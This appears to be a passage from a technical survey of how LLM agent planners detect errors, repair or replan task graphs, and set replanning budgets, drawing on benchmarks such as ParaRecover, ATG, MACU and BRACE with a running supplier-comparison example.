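Each response receives three scores out of 100, each the average of five items. The structure score reflects whether the new graph is valid, has the right dependencies and matches the written assessment. The diagnosis score reflects whether the model cites the right evidence, finds the root cause and identifies which later steps the error affects. The recovery score is higher if the new plan fixes everything the error affected, leaves the rest alone, keeps the original goal and wastes few rounds. "Completed" in the table is a separate measure of whether the run reached its final node using the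 model's plan.

| Model | Completed, Level 1 | Structure | Diagnosis | Recovery | Average, Level 1 | Average, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.8% | 73.6 | 78.9 | 55.2 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.1% | 74.3 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% | 57.5 | 81.8 | 41.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 66.9 | 61.7 | 48.2 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 49.9 | 46.2 | 29.8 | 42.0 | 36.9 |

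Every model in the table scored lowest on recovery. GPT-5.2 was the best at explaining what had gone wrong, but its new plans were much worse than Claude Opus 4.6's.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o mini were less than 6 points apart on completion but 27 points apart on the average of the three scores. Completion hides the difference because a run counts as completed if it reaches the final node within 40 rounds, however many of those rounds it wastes. One item in the recovery score measures the waste:

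efficiency = S × min(1, G/T)

S is 1 if the run was completed and 0 otherwise, G is the smallest number of rounds the task needs, and T is the number the run took. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.61 on Level 1. Dividing by its completion rate shows that G was on average about 64% of T in the runs it completed. For GPT-4o mini, the figure was about 40%.

One case began with a request for the layout of a vegetable garden. A tool returned nothing because one of its inputs had the wrong type. The agent noticed the empty result but blamed an earlier step, so it added a node to redo the whole workflow, which led to more errors. The run took 18 rounds when 6 would have been enough. It still counted as completed, with an efficiency of 0.33.

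Errors that produce no error message were harder to diagnose. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84.3 for diagnosis on Level 1 when a parameter name was wrong but 69.3 when a call was unnecessary. The discontinued product would produce no error message either, and ParaRecover has no category for it. All 14 of ParaRecover's error types are planning mistakes or tool failures, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a model notices that a valid result has undermined the plan.

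ParaRecover also simulates its tools. A language model generates a plausible result for each call, which lets Guan and colleagues control the errors but leaves out real delays and websites that change during a run. Completing a task therefore does not show that the agent would have succeeded with real tools.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded 13 of the 15 items. It gave the same grade as human annotators 81% of the time on samples of 400 cases per item. Guan and colleagues had refined its prompt using human grades, so agreement could be lower on new cases. They also repeated the grading for five models with GPT-4o as the judge, and the averages moved by less than 1.5 points, so favoritism toward DeepSeek's models is unlikely to explain the ranking. The low scores are harder to interpret because the judge was prompted to be strict by default, and a correct diagnosis loses marks if the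 model doesn't spell out its evidence. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the fact that none averaged 70.

### Relying on workers' reports

In ParaRecover, the model receives the tools' results, but a planner that manages whole agents often receives only their reports. DAGent's planner, for example, bases each status on the worker's own summary and stated confidence. The planner therefore doesn't have to read every page the worker read, but it has to judge the work from evidence the worker supplies.

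A report can mislead the planner even if everything in it is true. The worker on B might report supplier 2's price with a confidence of 0.95 and leave out the notice about the discontinued product, because its instruction covered only the price. In *CoAgent*'s server example, both agents did their own jobs and reported success, but neither could see that the trial copy was faulty.

Workers can also be confident and wrong, and these undetected errors compound when a later step combines several answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 nodes return a wrong answer, and that workers express doubt about half of their wrong answers and a tenth of their right ones. If the planner re-examines only the doubtful answers, it checks 18 nodes and accepts the other 82, of which 10 are wrong. If the final step combines five accepted answers and the errors are independent, the chance that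 all five are right is (72/82)⁵, or about 52%.

When confidence is low, DAGent sends another worker to try a different search. This second search is useful, but a wrong result with high confidence would not trigger it. Liu, Sun and Tan's component tests removed the whole summary at once, so they do not show how much the confidence scores help on their own.

The planner could instead look at the evidence. The Supervisor in Task-Decoupled Planning judges each subtask from its recorded actions and results, so it might see the notice on supplier 2's page. This takes more reading, and a supervisor that uses the same model as the worker may misread the page in the same way. Flash-Searcher repeats some searches for a different reason. If a subtask needs information that an earlier one has not yet produced, the agent can search for it early and use what it finds. Once the earlier subtask finishes,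 the agent searches again and corrects any work that relied on a wrong guess.

Another model can check the work independently, but its accuracy depends on what it has to compare the work with. In Liu, Sun and Tan's experiments, a model that graded final answers against reference answers agreed with the human majority on 97% of 150 cases. ParaRecover's judge, which assessed reasoning and plans, matched human grades 81% of the time. The gap is partly due to the grading scales, since the first judge chose between two grades and the second among three. Still, a planner in the middle of a run has no reference answer, so its task is closer to the harder one of assessing reasoning and plans.

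Software can do some checks without a model, such as running tests on code or checking conditions like those in GraSP's nodes. In the supplier job, the planner could require B to return the product's price and whether it is on sale, and the scheduler could hold D back if it isn't. But the planner would have to specify this condition before the run, and it cannot list every surprise that a web page might contain.

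## Changing the graph: retry, repair or full replan

When supplier 2 turns out to have discontinued the product, the planner has to decide how much of the plan to change. Too small a change may leave the memo recommending something nobody can buy, while too large a change makes the agent repeat work that was fine.

### The possible changes

These are the main options, roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

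| Response | Is the graph still valid? | Which finished results stay usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the node again | Yes | All except the node's own and any that used it |
| Change the node's instruction, inputs or worker | Yes, unless it now needs another node's result | The same |
| Add a node | Yes, if this creates no cycle | All, if only unstarted nodes wait for it |
| Remove a node | Yes, once nothing refers to it | All that did not use its result |
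| Rewire dependencies | Yes, if this creates no cycle | All, if the changed edges lead only to unstarted nodes |
| Cancel a running node | Yes, once its successors can do without it | All, but the node's partial work may be lost |
| Replan everything left | Only if the new graph passes the checks | Those that the new plan refers to |

Rewording a node's instruction can change which results the node needs. If the planner changed D's instruction to include delivery terms, D would need a result from E. E already depends on D, so the change would create a cycle.

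A new edge u → v creates a cycle exactly when a path already leads from v to u. The planner can safely add an edge from a finished node to one that has not started, because everything upstream of a finished node has also finished. If v has already run when the edge is added, it ran without something it needed, so its result may be wrong.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a program that lets people make many of these edits on a drawing of the plan graph. The program can also split one node into two or merge several into one. Merging can create a cycle. If someone merged D and F, for example, E and the combined node would each wait for the other.

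A scheduler can easily cancel a node, but cancelling it cleanly can be hard. Wei points out that a step stopped midway may leave partial results or side effects, so the system needs a way to undo them, and the undoing can itself fail. A database update stopped halfway might need to be undone, but a web search would not.

### Repairing the supplier job

At minute 6, A, B and C have finished and the other three nodes have not started. Suppose the planner decides to look for a third supplier. It adds G, which finds one in 3 minutes, and H, which fetches that supplier's prices in 5. It then replaces the edge B → D with H → D, and changes D's second input from `$B.prices` to `$H.prices`.

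| Node | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| A | Its result stays usable |
| B | Its price is useless, but its finding explains the change of plan |
| C | Its result stays usable |
| D | It stays in the plan with one new input and one new predecessor |
| E | It stays unchanged, because `$D.cheaper` can refer to supplier 3 |
| F | It stays unchanged |
| G, H | The planner adds them, with the edge G → H |

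D now starts at minute 14, and the memo is ready at minute 24. C's exchange rate is still correct, but the planner would need to add another rate lookup if supplier 3 priced in a third currency.

A full replan could produce the same graph, but the planner would have to rewrite D, E and F, which need almost no change. It would waste more if it started from the original request and ignored what the run had already produced. It would then fetch supplier 1's prices and the exchange rate again, duplicating 5 minutes of work. With three workers, those fetches would run alongside G and H, so the memo would still be ready at minute 24. With one worker, they would delay the memo by 5 minutes.

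The planner could also drop the comparison. It would remove D, point E at supplier 1 and give F the prices from A. The memo would then be ready at minute 14. This is the quicker repair, but the user asked for a comparison of two suppliers, and the planner cannot tell from the graph whether a memo about one is good enough.

If the planner detects the problem only at minute 9, D has finished and E is running. Whether to cancel E depends on which supplier D chose. If D chose supplier 2, E is checking the terms for a product that no longer exists. If D chose supplier 1, the check is still accurate, and F will need it if supplier 1 also beats supplier 3.

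### Atomic Task Graph's search for the smallest repair

In the supplier job, we could find the right repair by looking at the graph. *Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method, which depends on how the paper's system (ATG) first builds the plan.

ATG starts with a few large steps and divides each one until every node is a single tool call. The nodes that replace a step must together take the same inputs and provide a compatible output, so the rest of the graph doesn't have to change. ATG also keeps a copy of the graph from each round of division. In one example, a user requests travel advice based on tomorrow's weather in Beijing. ATG first splits the request into retrieving the weather, determining what the traveller needs and writing the advice. It later divides these into smaller steps, such as calling a weather service, deciding whether an umbrella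 is necessary and choosing what clothes to take.

When nodes fail, ATG traces them back through this history to their lowest common ancestor, the smallest earlier step they all came from. If the umbrella and clothing judgments both fail, their lowest common ancestor is probably the step that determined the traveller's needs. If the call to the weather service also fails, the lowest common ancestor is the whole task, so the possible repair is much larger.

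The ancestor sets a boundary for the repair. Within it, ATG selects the failed nodes, the relevant earlier context and the later nodes that the failure affects, and freezes everything else. The model can then replace a tool, insert a missing node or adjust dependencies, as long as the repaired part still connects to the rest of the graph in the same way. Adding G and H to the supplier job would meet this condition if the first plan had a step called "gather two suppliers' prices". Dropping the comparison would break the condition because that step would no longer supply two sets of prices.

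Before execution, ATG also has the model simulate the plan to find likely faults, which Zhang and colleagues call a thought experiment. With the small model Mistral-7B, this step flagged 24.6% of plans as risky on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The table compares the full system, two versions with a component removed, ReAct and an earlier graph planner called Plan-over-Graph. All use Mistral-7B, and scores are out of 100.

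| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.6 | 19.1 |
| Plan-over-Graph | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| ATG without repair | 48.0 | 43.3 |
| ATG without the thought experiment | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Full ATG | 55.7 | 49.8 |

On WebShop, the simulated store, ATG scored 62.8, compared with 24.2 for Plan-over-Graph. ATG also beat every rival method with two other small models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. With Llama-3-8B it scored 63.7 on ALFWorld, higher than ReAct's 41.2 with GPT-4.

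Local repair clearly helps, but it accounts for only 7.7 points of ATG's 32-point lead over Plan-over-Graph on ALFWorld. The ablation also compares local repair with no local repair, so it doesn't show that local repair works better than a full replan.

ATG averaged 18.4 steps per ALFWorld task and ReAct averaged 31.4, but parallel branches count as a single step, so the amount of work may have fallen by less. The models used to test ATG are also very weak by current standards. In Xia and colleagues' tests of GraSP, plain ReAct with DeepSeek V3.2 scored 66.4 on ALFWorld, higher than any of ATG's scores there, although the two teams may have used different tasks. A stronger model makes fewer of the mistakes that ATG repairs, so it might gain less from ATG.

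### Faults that do not stay downstream

A simpler rule is to redo the faulty node and all its descendants. If v is the faulty node, the set to redo is

{v} ∪ {w : a path leads from v to w}

For a fault in C, this rule selects C, D, E and F and keeps the results of A and B. The rule is correct if the fault began at v and all its effects travelled along edges, but either condition can fail.

A problem may start upstream of the node where it appears. Suppose C fetches the rate for the wrong pair of currencies. Nothing looks wrong until D's output shows supplier 1 as a hundred times as expensive as supplier 2. If the planner treats D as faulty, it runs D again with the same bad rate and gets the same answer. It needs to check D's inputs, find the earliest wrong result, and then follow the edges forward from there. Looking too far back is also a mistake, as in ParaRecover's vegetable-garden case.

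ATG partly accounts for this by including earlier context in the part it repairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that failures can still be hard to locate when observations are noisy or the cause is many steps away.

The second condition fails when a step changes something that other steps share. Suppose A and B use the same purchasing account, and B switches its display currency to dollars while A is still reading prices. A is not a descendant of B, so the rule keeps A's result, although some of its prices may be in the wrong currency. Rerunning B would not correct them. ATG can have this problem because its edges represent only data dependencies.

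The rule can also cause unnecessary reruns. If B runs again and returns the same price, D's inputs are unchanged, so the scheduler can keep D's old result. This is safe only if D doesn't depend on any side effects of B.

### Is repair better than starting again?

Planning researchers debated whether to repair a plan or replan long before language models. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that modifying an old plan is no easier in the worst case than writing a new one, contrary to a common assumption. Modification can even be harder if the new plan has to keep as many of the old steps as possible, because the program must find a plan that both works and resembles the old one. For some restricted planning problems, a program can find a new plan in polynomial time, but finding one that keeps a given number of old steps is NP-complete, which means that no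 fast general method is known. This is true even when the new goal differs from the old one by a single condition.

Nebel and Koehler accepted that repair might well save time in practice, and they recommended keeping as many existing steps as possible when there is a separate reason to retain them.

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) gave such a reason in *Plan stability*, arguing that a new plan should stay close to the old one, a property they called stability. Their repair program produced more stable plans than replanning from scratch, and could do so more efficiently. These results are consistent with the 1995 proofs, which concern worst cases and the largest possible reuse. A program can avoid the hardest version of the problem by accepting a plan that is similar enough to the old one. According to *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, no earlier planning system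 guaranteed the smallest possible change.

Fox and colleagues measured the difference between an old plan P and a new plan P′ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

D(P, P′) = |P \ P′| + |P′ \ P|

The repaired supplier plan has a difference of 4, counting the removal of the old D and the addition of the new D, G and H. The measure is harder to apply to a language model's plan, because the model may describe the same step in different words.

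In *The Metrics Matter!*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) give two reasons to care about stability: other agents may have based their own plans on the old one, and human supervisors need an explanation of each change. They distinguish three ways to replan: start again, keep the plan similar, or keep the commitments that others rely on. In their tests on a simulated warehouse, none of these aims was a good substitute for another. For example, if a manager needs the memo by minute 20, the repair with the third supplier keeps most of the old plan but breaks that commitment. Dropping the comparison changes the plan more but meets the deadline.

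These reasons for stability also apply to language-model agents, but the older proofs concern the work of finding a plan, and an agent usually spends far more time and money carrying one out. Six short node records are quick to rewrite, while a node that runs a whole agent may take an hour. Keeping finished results therefore matters more than keeping the wording of steps that have not started.

He et al. tested how well GPT-4o revises different kinds of plans. They made 1,150 damaged versions of 200 correct plans and gave GPT-4o an instruction for fixing each one. GPT-4o either rewrote the whole plan, rewrote only a selected part, or wrote a list of edits for software to apply. The researchers also executed the revised plans for a set of mathematics problems.

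| Method of revision | Revisions that software could apply | Correct answers in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole plan | 100% | 84.0% |
| Rewrite one part, seeing only that part | 97.6% | 54.5% |
| Rewrite one part, seeing the whole plan | 98.6% | 65.7% |
| Write a list of edits | 78.8% | 55.3% |

The last column leaves out revisions that the software could not apply. Counting them as wrong would lower the score for lists of edits to about 44%. Lists of edits worked well for small changes. When the model had to change a node's description, they led to 90.7% correct answers, compared with 86.0% for rewriting everything. They did badly when the model had to add a node, scoring 26.8% compared with 86.0%. Adding a node can require several edits to nodes and edges, and an early mistake spoils the later ones.

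This is weaker evidence for full replans than it first appears, because the plans had not started running and there were no finished results to lose. Rewriting the whole plan left 97.3% to 100% of the unrelated nodes unchanged, depending on the type of edit, while rewriting only a part left all of them unchanged. During a run, one accidental change could make the scheduler repeat an hour of work. The plans were also small, and GPT-4o is an old model.

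A sensible compromise would be to show the planner the whole graph and let it rewrite any node that has not started, while software locks the finished nodes. The planner would still need a way to mark a finished result as wrong.

### Graph Harness and fixed plan versions

Wei's proposed system, Graph Harness, gives each plan a version number and keeps its nodes and edges fixed while that version runs. To add a node, the planner has to issue a new version. Anyone investigating a failure later can then tell exactly which plan the agent was following.

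Graph Harness separates the work into three layers. The planning layer writes the graph, the execution layer runs it, and the recovery layer diagnoses failures and chooses a response. Only the planning and recovery layers can see records of past failures, to avoid confusing the workers. But a worker retrying a step then can't see why the last attempt failed, and may make the same mistake again.

The recovery layer has three responses, which it must try in order:

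1. **Retry:** run the node again without changing it, for example after a network error.
2. **Local patch:** change the node's settings but leave the graph alone, for example after an output breaks the node's requirements.
3. **Full replan:** ask for a new version of the plan, for example because a dependency is missing.

The software enforces the order by recording what it has tried. It rejects a patch to a node it has not retried, and it rejects a full replan until it has patched every failed node. Wei wants these rules to prevent an agent from replanning repeatedly without making progress. In a survey of agent projects, Wei saw such loops in three of four graph-based systems and in none of seven that used state machines, which allow only predefined moves between states. The sample is tiny, and Wei acknowledges that other reviewers might classify the systems differently.

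Wei proves that every version of a plan comes to an end. If node v has a time limit τᵥ and may be retried bᵥ times, the total running time is at most

Σ τᵥ(bᵥ + 1)

plus any time spent waiting for people, which also has a limit. With a limit of 10 minutes and two retries for each of the six supplier nodes, this gives 6 × 10 × 3 = 180 minutes. The proof guarantees that the run stops, but some nodes may have failed by then. It also covers only one version, so the whole job is sure to end only if there is a limit on the number of replans.

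Graph Harness is a design with termination proofs but no experiments, and its strict order of responses looks like a weakness. Suppose B must return a product that is on sale, so the discontinued product counts as a failure. The recovery layer runs B again and then patches it before asking for a new plan, although neither attempt can put the product back on sale. If B first fails at minute 6 and the retry and patched attempt take 6 minutes each, the planner starts looking for a third supplier at minute 18 instead of minute 6. Wei's examples use a full replan for a missing dependency, yet the rule still requires a retry and a patch first.

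Wei proposes an experiment that adds local patches and then full replans to the same system, one at a time, to measure what each contributes. The ATG ablations do not measure this. A version that could skip straight to a full replan would also be worth testing.

### Retrying an email or a payment

A retry changes the graph least, but it can do the most damage outside it because it may repeat an action that already succeeded. Suppose the supplier job ends by paying a deposit, and the payment tool times out. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through even though no reply arrived in time. If the scheduler runs the node again, the supplier may receive two deposits.

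Wei would therefore classify each node by its side effects. The scheduler could freely retry a node that only reads, but would allow fewer retries for one that writes, deletes or notifies someone. Before retrying a payment, the scheduler should check the account, because even one retry is too many if the first payment went through. Some payment services also accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key.

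Retrying a node that sends an email can send the email twice. A language model may word the message differently each time, so a filter that looks for identical emails would miss the duplicate. Retrying a whole agent is riskier, since it may have sent the email early on and then failed at something unrelated. It helps to write the email in one node and send it in another, so that retrying after a failure in the writing node can't send a second message.

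Removing a node from the plan does not reverse what it did. If the agent has already told supplier 2 to expect an order, the repair needs a new node that sends a correction. A full replan can easily miss this correction if the planner is given only the original request and the reusable results. The planner also needs a list of everything the run has sent, paid or deleted, including the actions of nodes no longer in the plan.

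## Fixed replanning budgets

A planner that can always add another node may never finish, so many systems give it a replanning budget, a limit set before the run on how often it may change the plan. The limit is hard to choose because an agent whose budget is too small gets stuck with a plan that has already failed, but a budget that is too large lets it work for hours on a task it cannot do.

### Why systems limit replanning

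Every review of the plan takes time and money, and later reviews tend to take more because the planner has more history to read. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) measured replanning requests on a simulated navigation task. A request averaged 2,847 tokens and 2.3 seconds with one agent, and 38,924 tokens and 29.7 seconds with eight.

A limit also stops endless retries, like the replanning loops that Wei saw in graph-based agent projects.

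The planner may also change a plan that was fine. Suppose that when A returns supplier 1's prices at minute 4, the planner adds a 4-minute node to check them on another website. The prices turn out to be the same, but D now starts at minute 8 instead of minute 6, so the memo is two minutes late. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that agents that planned before every action did worse on long tasks, but that never planning also limited performance.

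### What a budget can count

| Limit on | What it prevents | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to the graph | Large or frequent rewrites | Any number of reviews that change nothing |
| Planner calls | The cost and delay of constant reviews | A complete rewrite in one call |
| Attempts per node | Retrying the same step forever | A new node that tries the same thing under another name |
| Tokens per call | Slow, expensive calls | Any number of short calls |
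| Time | A run that never ends | Spending all of it on one bad branch |

These limits can give different results on the same job. The repair that brings in a third supplier takes three edits, because the planner adds G and H and changes D, so a budget of two edits would rule it out. A budget of two planner calls would also rule it out if the planner reviews the plan after every node, because it would use both calls when C and A finish, before B reveals the problem at minute 6. A limit of one attempt per node would allow the repair, since no node runs twice.

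### Multi-Agent Computer Use

The best-documented replanning budget for a plan graph is in Koh and colleagues' system, Multi-Agent Computer Use (MACU). It works as follows:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a first graph, and software checks that the graph is valid.
2. The scheduler starts the nodes on the ready frontier, with up to four workers running at once.
3. When a worker finishes its node, the planner chooses which of its files to keep. It can also ask the worker to continue or to summarize what it did.
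4. The planner reviews the graph, using the worker's answer, recent screenshots and earlier results. It either leaves the graph alone or adds, removes, changes or cancels nodes. Software rejects any change that would create a cycle or alter a finished node.
5. This continues until the final node is ready, and the planner then writes the answer. If the planner uses up its budget of B = 10 before that, the remaining nodes run as they stand.

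The planner also reviews the graph when a worker slot is idle, and may check once on a long-running node. A separate limit stops each desktop task after 90 minutes and each web task after three hours.

The prompts in the paper's appendix show how Koh and colleagues wanted the planner to use its budget. They instruct it to start with a graph of a few large steps and no speculative branches. If a user wants the cheapest hotel in New York, the planner should send one worker to one booking site rather than four workers to four sites. For a short request, it should pass the user's own words to a single worker and replan later if necessary.

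During the run, the prompt includes the number of changes remaining and the instruction "Treat each replan as a scarce resource." Retrying a failed node that other nodes depend on is a good reason to change the graph, but rewording an instruction without changing what the worker will do is not.

Some routine work also uses the budget. Since workers see only their own instructions, the planner may need to write a finished node's result into the instructions of the nodes that follow. In the supplier job, a placeholder gives E the name of the cheaper supplier without using any budget. In MACU, the planner would have to edit E's instruction, and under the prompt's rules that edit counts against the budget. A long chain of steps could therefore use up the budget even if nothing went wrong, and later workers would then start without results they need.

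### Four ways of counting to ten

Koh and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of what uses a unit of the budget. The table applies each account to the supplier job with the third-supplier repair, on the assumption that placeholders pass on the results. It leaves out reviews for idle slots and long-running nodes.

| Part of the paper | What uses a unit | Units used |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Each edit | 3 |
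| Algorithm | Each review after a finished node, even if nothing changes | 7 |
| Planner's prompt | Each decision that changes the graph | 1 |
| Budget experiment | The first graph, then later changes | At least 2 |

The algorithm also differs from the prompt in that it does not count reviews for idle slots. These reviews could therefore keep changing the graph after the budget runs out, when, according to the prompt, no further change of any kind is possible.

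The prompt is probably the best guide to how the planner behaved, because it includes the remaining count. But anyone reusing B = 10 would have to decide what counts toward the limit. If every review does, a run with more than ten nodes loses the ability to adapt partway through, even if it has gone smoothly.

### What a larger budget achieved

Koh and colleagues varied the budget on 36 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as changing settings and editing documents. The planner was Claude Opus 4.6, and the workers used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The dollar figures cover only the planner.

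| Budget B | Meaning in this experiment | Tasks completed | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No planning | 9 of 36 | 25.0% | $0.00 |
| 1 | A first graph that cannot change | 10 of 36 | 27.8% | $0.08 |
| 5 | Some changes allowed | 17 of 36 | 47.2% | $0.41 |
| 10 | More changes allowed | 21 of 36 | 58.3% | $0.46 |

The agent completed one more task with a fixed graph than with no graph, which is not evidence of a benefit. Letting the planner change the graph made a much bigger difference. If replanning budgets of 1 and 10 were equally good, a gap as large as 10 completed tasks versus 21 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, assuming the two sets of runs are independent.

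The sample is too small to say much about the budgets in between. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is roughly 32% to 63% with a budget of 5 and 42% to 73% with a budget of 10, so the four extra tasks could easily be due to chance. Success was still rising at the largest budget tested, so the experiment gives no reason to think that 10 is enough, although Koh and colleagues used that budget in their main experiments.

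Doubling the budget from 5 to 10 raised the planner's cost by only 12%, which suggests that most runs did not need the extra changes. If so, a high limit on tasks like these adds little cost and still allows more changes in the runs that need them.

The small workers may also have made replanning look more valuable than it usually is, because weak workers fail often and leave the planner more to fix. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B as the worker, the planner cost $0.21 per task across all of OSWorld, less than half its cost in this experiment. The 36 tasks may also have been harder than average.

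### How often plans changed

The main experiments used the larger workers and a budget of 10. They covered OSWorld and three sets of web tasks: Online-Mind2Web, WebTailBench-v2 and Odysseys, whose 200 tasks are the longest. The last column is the average growth divided by the share of tasks in which the graph changed.

| Benchmark | Tasks in which the graph changed | Average nodes, first → final | Average edges, first → final | Nodes gained per changed graph |
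|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 45.7% | 2.3 → 2.9 | 1.5 → 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 68.0% | 2.1 → 4.3 | 1.1 → 2.1 | 3.2 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 73.5% | 2.3 → 4.2 | 1.5 → 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Odysseys | 74.5% | 6.0 → 7.6 | 8.0 → 8.3 | 2.1 |

Three quarters of the first plans for Odysseys were changed, but a change does not necessarily mean the plan was wrong. Writing one node's result into the next node's instruction also counts as a change, and the planner was instructed to start with a small graph.

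The graphs that changed gained only one to three nodes on average. Odysseys graphs gained more nodes than edges, perhaps because the planner disconnects failed attempts from the final step to keep their errors out of the answer.

Hard tasks can need more edits than the average suggests. In the Petfinder search for short-haired dogs, the planner added four nodes after the first attempt timed out. Adding these nodes and connecting each to the final step could take eight edits, which is most of the budget if every edit counts toward it.

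### BRACE and the cost of delay

A limit on the number of changes does not control when they happen or how long each one takes. This matters for a robot because the world keeps moving while the planner runs. Liu, You and colleagues designed a controller called BRACE for this situation.

Certain events can trigger a replan, such as a failed action, a safety warning or a timer. BRACE lets the trigger through at step t only if

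Δₜ ≥ δ and κₜ ≥ ω

Here Δₜ is the number of steps since the last planner call, and κₜ is the number since the plan last changed. The threshold δ is a cooldown between calls, and ω gives each new plan a minimum time to work. Repeated failures can override both. If BRACE allows the call, it also sets a deadline and a maximum prompt length, and a separate model shortens the prompt to fit.

BRACE uses simple rules rather than estimating how much a new plan would help and comparing that with the delay, the approach recommended in older work on metareasoning (reasoning about when to think).

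The controller and the shorter prompts helped in different cases. The table shows the share of planner calls that missed their deadline in two simulated tasks. Every version succeeded at both tasks, so the success rates don't reflect these delays.

| Version | Navigation, 2.5-second deadline | Passing a shoe, 0.25-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.5% | 100% |
| Shorter prompts only | 3.6% | 100% |
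| Controller only | 85.3% | 50% |
| Both | 4.7% | 50% |

In navigation, the shorter prompts accounted for all of the improvement. Keeping only the latest 20 tokens did even better, with no missed deadlines. In the shoe task, only the controller reduced missed deadlines.

On a harder version of the shoe task, a fixed plan and unrestricted replanning both failed every time, while BRACE succeeded in 80% of runs. BRACE replanned more often than the unrestricted system, 36.8 times per run against 30.4, so a low limit on replans might have prevented these successes. With a real robot arm, BRACE replanned less often than the unrestricted system, about two times per trial against between three and four, and succeeded in 18 of 50 trials against 9 of 50.

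Forced waiting can lower the success rate. Liu, You and colleagues built a simplified simulation in which constant replanning and deadlocks cause failure. Without BRACE, the system called the planner 167 times per run and succeeded 5% of the time. The best version of BRACE, with both waiting periods set to zero, needed 14 calls and succeeded 98.3% of the time. A cooldown of three steps lowered success to 81.7%, and making each plan last at least two steps lowered it to 75.0%. BRACE's gain seems to have come from detecting deadlocks quickly.

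Meeting deadlines did not guarantee safety either. When eight simulated agents crossed an intersection, BRACE cut missed deadlines from 100% to 4.7%, but near misses rose from 24.7 to 29.2 per run.

### When the budget runs out

In MACU, running out of replanning budget has no visible effect on the answer. The remaining nodes run, and the planner combines whatever they return. The general prompt for this last step includes an instruction to give a coherent response to the task, but none to say what is missing.

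Other systems stop when the budget runs out. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that must leave one building, travel to another and find an object inside. Each of the mission's four stages has a budget of three replans, shared by all the steps in that stage. If a check fails after the third replan, the stage fails and the mission ends. Leaving the building might involve finding the stairs, going down them and reaching the exit, and trouble with the stairs could use up all three replans. DAGent allows three attempts at each subtask, so one hard step would not reduce the attempts left for another.

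A single stage can also use up the robot's entire mission limit of 800 actions, because three replans allow four attempts at a stage, each lasting up to 200 steps. The agent completed 7 of 174 full missions, while a fixed sequence of the same navigation models completed 2. Shu and colleagues did not vary the number of replans, so there is no evidence that three is a good choice.

A budget can also trigger replanning instead of forbidding it. The system in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* counts completed agent calls and pauses when the count reaches its limit. A task manager can then add new information or switch to more urgent work before the planner revises the graph. This guarantees a regular review but does not limit the total number of replans.

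*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) handles an exhausted budget more openly. Its research system divides a question into a tree of subtasks with dependencies between them. If the tree cannot produce an answer, the planner may build a new one, once per question, using the evidence gathered so far. Each subtask also has limits on decisions and time, and the whole question has an eight-hour limit, with half an hour reserved for finishing. If these budgets run out, the system writes up what it found and lists the requirements it could not meet. For the supplier job, that might mean a memo with supplier 1's price and a note that no second supplier was available. A user can act on that memo, but would be misled by a confident comparison that includes a discontinued product.

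### One number for unequal tasks

The need for replanning can be uneven across questions. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research, HTN-Orchestrate answered 184 correctly and rebuilt its tree for only 35. In one of these 35 cases, it had failed to find a music blog post listing 24 songs. The new tree kept the earlier findings, including the posts already ruled out, and added a search based on the blog's weekly features. It also continued the search for the post, and that search found the list and the right song.

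Without rebuilding, the system answered 179 questions correctly, and the average time per question fell from 58 to 47 minutes. The full system was right on nine questions that this version missed and wrong on four that this version got right, so the difference in accuracy could be chance.

The system rebuilt its tree for 14.7% of the questions it answered correctly and 50% of those it got wrong. This gap probably reflects question difficulty rather than harm from rebuilding, since hard questions are more likely both to need a new tree and to be answered wrongly. Eight of the 16 wrong answers came after the system had used its only rebuild, and a second might have corrected some of them. In the other eight cases, the system never used its one rebuild, so a larger budget would not have helped unless the system also got better at detecting problems.

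A fixed replanning budget is only a maximum, so a high limit adds no work to tasks that don't need replanning. More than half of the OSWorld tasks finished without any change to the graph. The limit affects only hard tasks, and it is the same for those that need one more attempt and those that are impossible. Koh and colleagues advise tuning the budget to the workload, but tasks within one workload also differ in how much replanning they need.

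Scaling the budget with the size of the graph would be a simple improvement, since a plan with 40 nodes has more places to fail than one with four. Resetting the budget at each stage, as Shu and colleagues do, has a similar effect. A scheduler could also allow another change only if the previous one had produced a new finding, which would stop a planner from repeating a failed search without cutting off one that was making progress.

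Paglieri and colleagues instead train the model to decide when planning is worthwhile. In Crafter, a survival game, their agents learned from less experience and achieved more complex goals. A developer would still want a firm limit on time or money, because a model that misjudges its progress may also misjudge whether to plan again.

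## Fixing a plan too early, and the reasons to fix it

A planner would need to replan less often if it put off the decisions it was likely to get wrong. This is the main reason to write a plan a little at a time, but there are also good reasons to settle the whole plan before work begins.

### The argument for waiting

The case against early planning rests on four premises:

1. The planner knows least about the job before any step has run.
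2. A plan for the whole job needs facts that the planner does not have yet, so the planner guesses them.
3. Later steps depend on those guesses, so one wrong guess can spoil many steps.
4. Correcting a plan costs more than waiting to write it.

If all four hold, the planner should leave each decision open until it has the information to make it.

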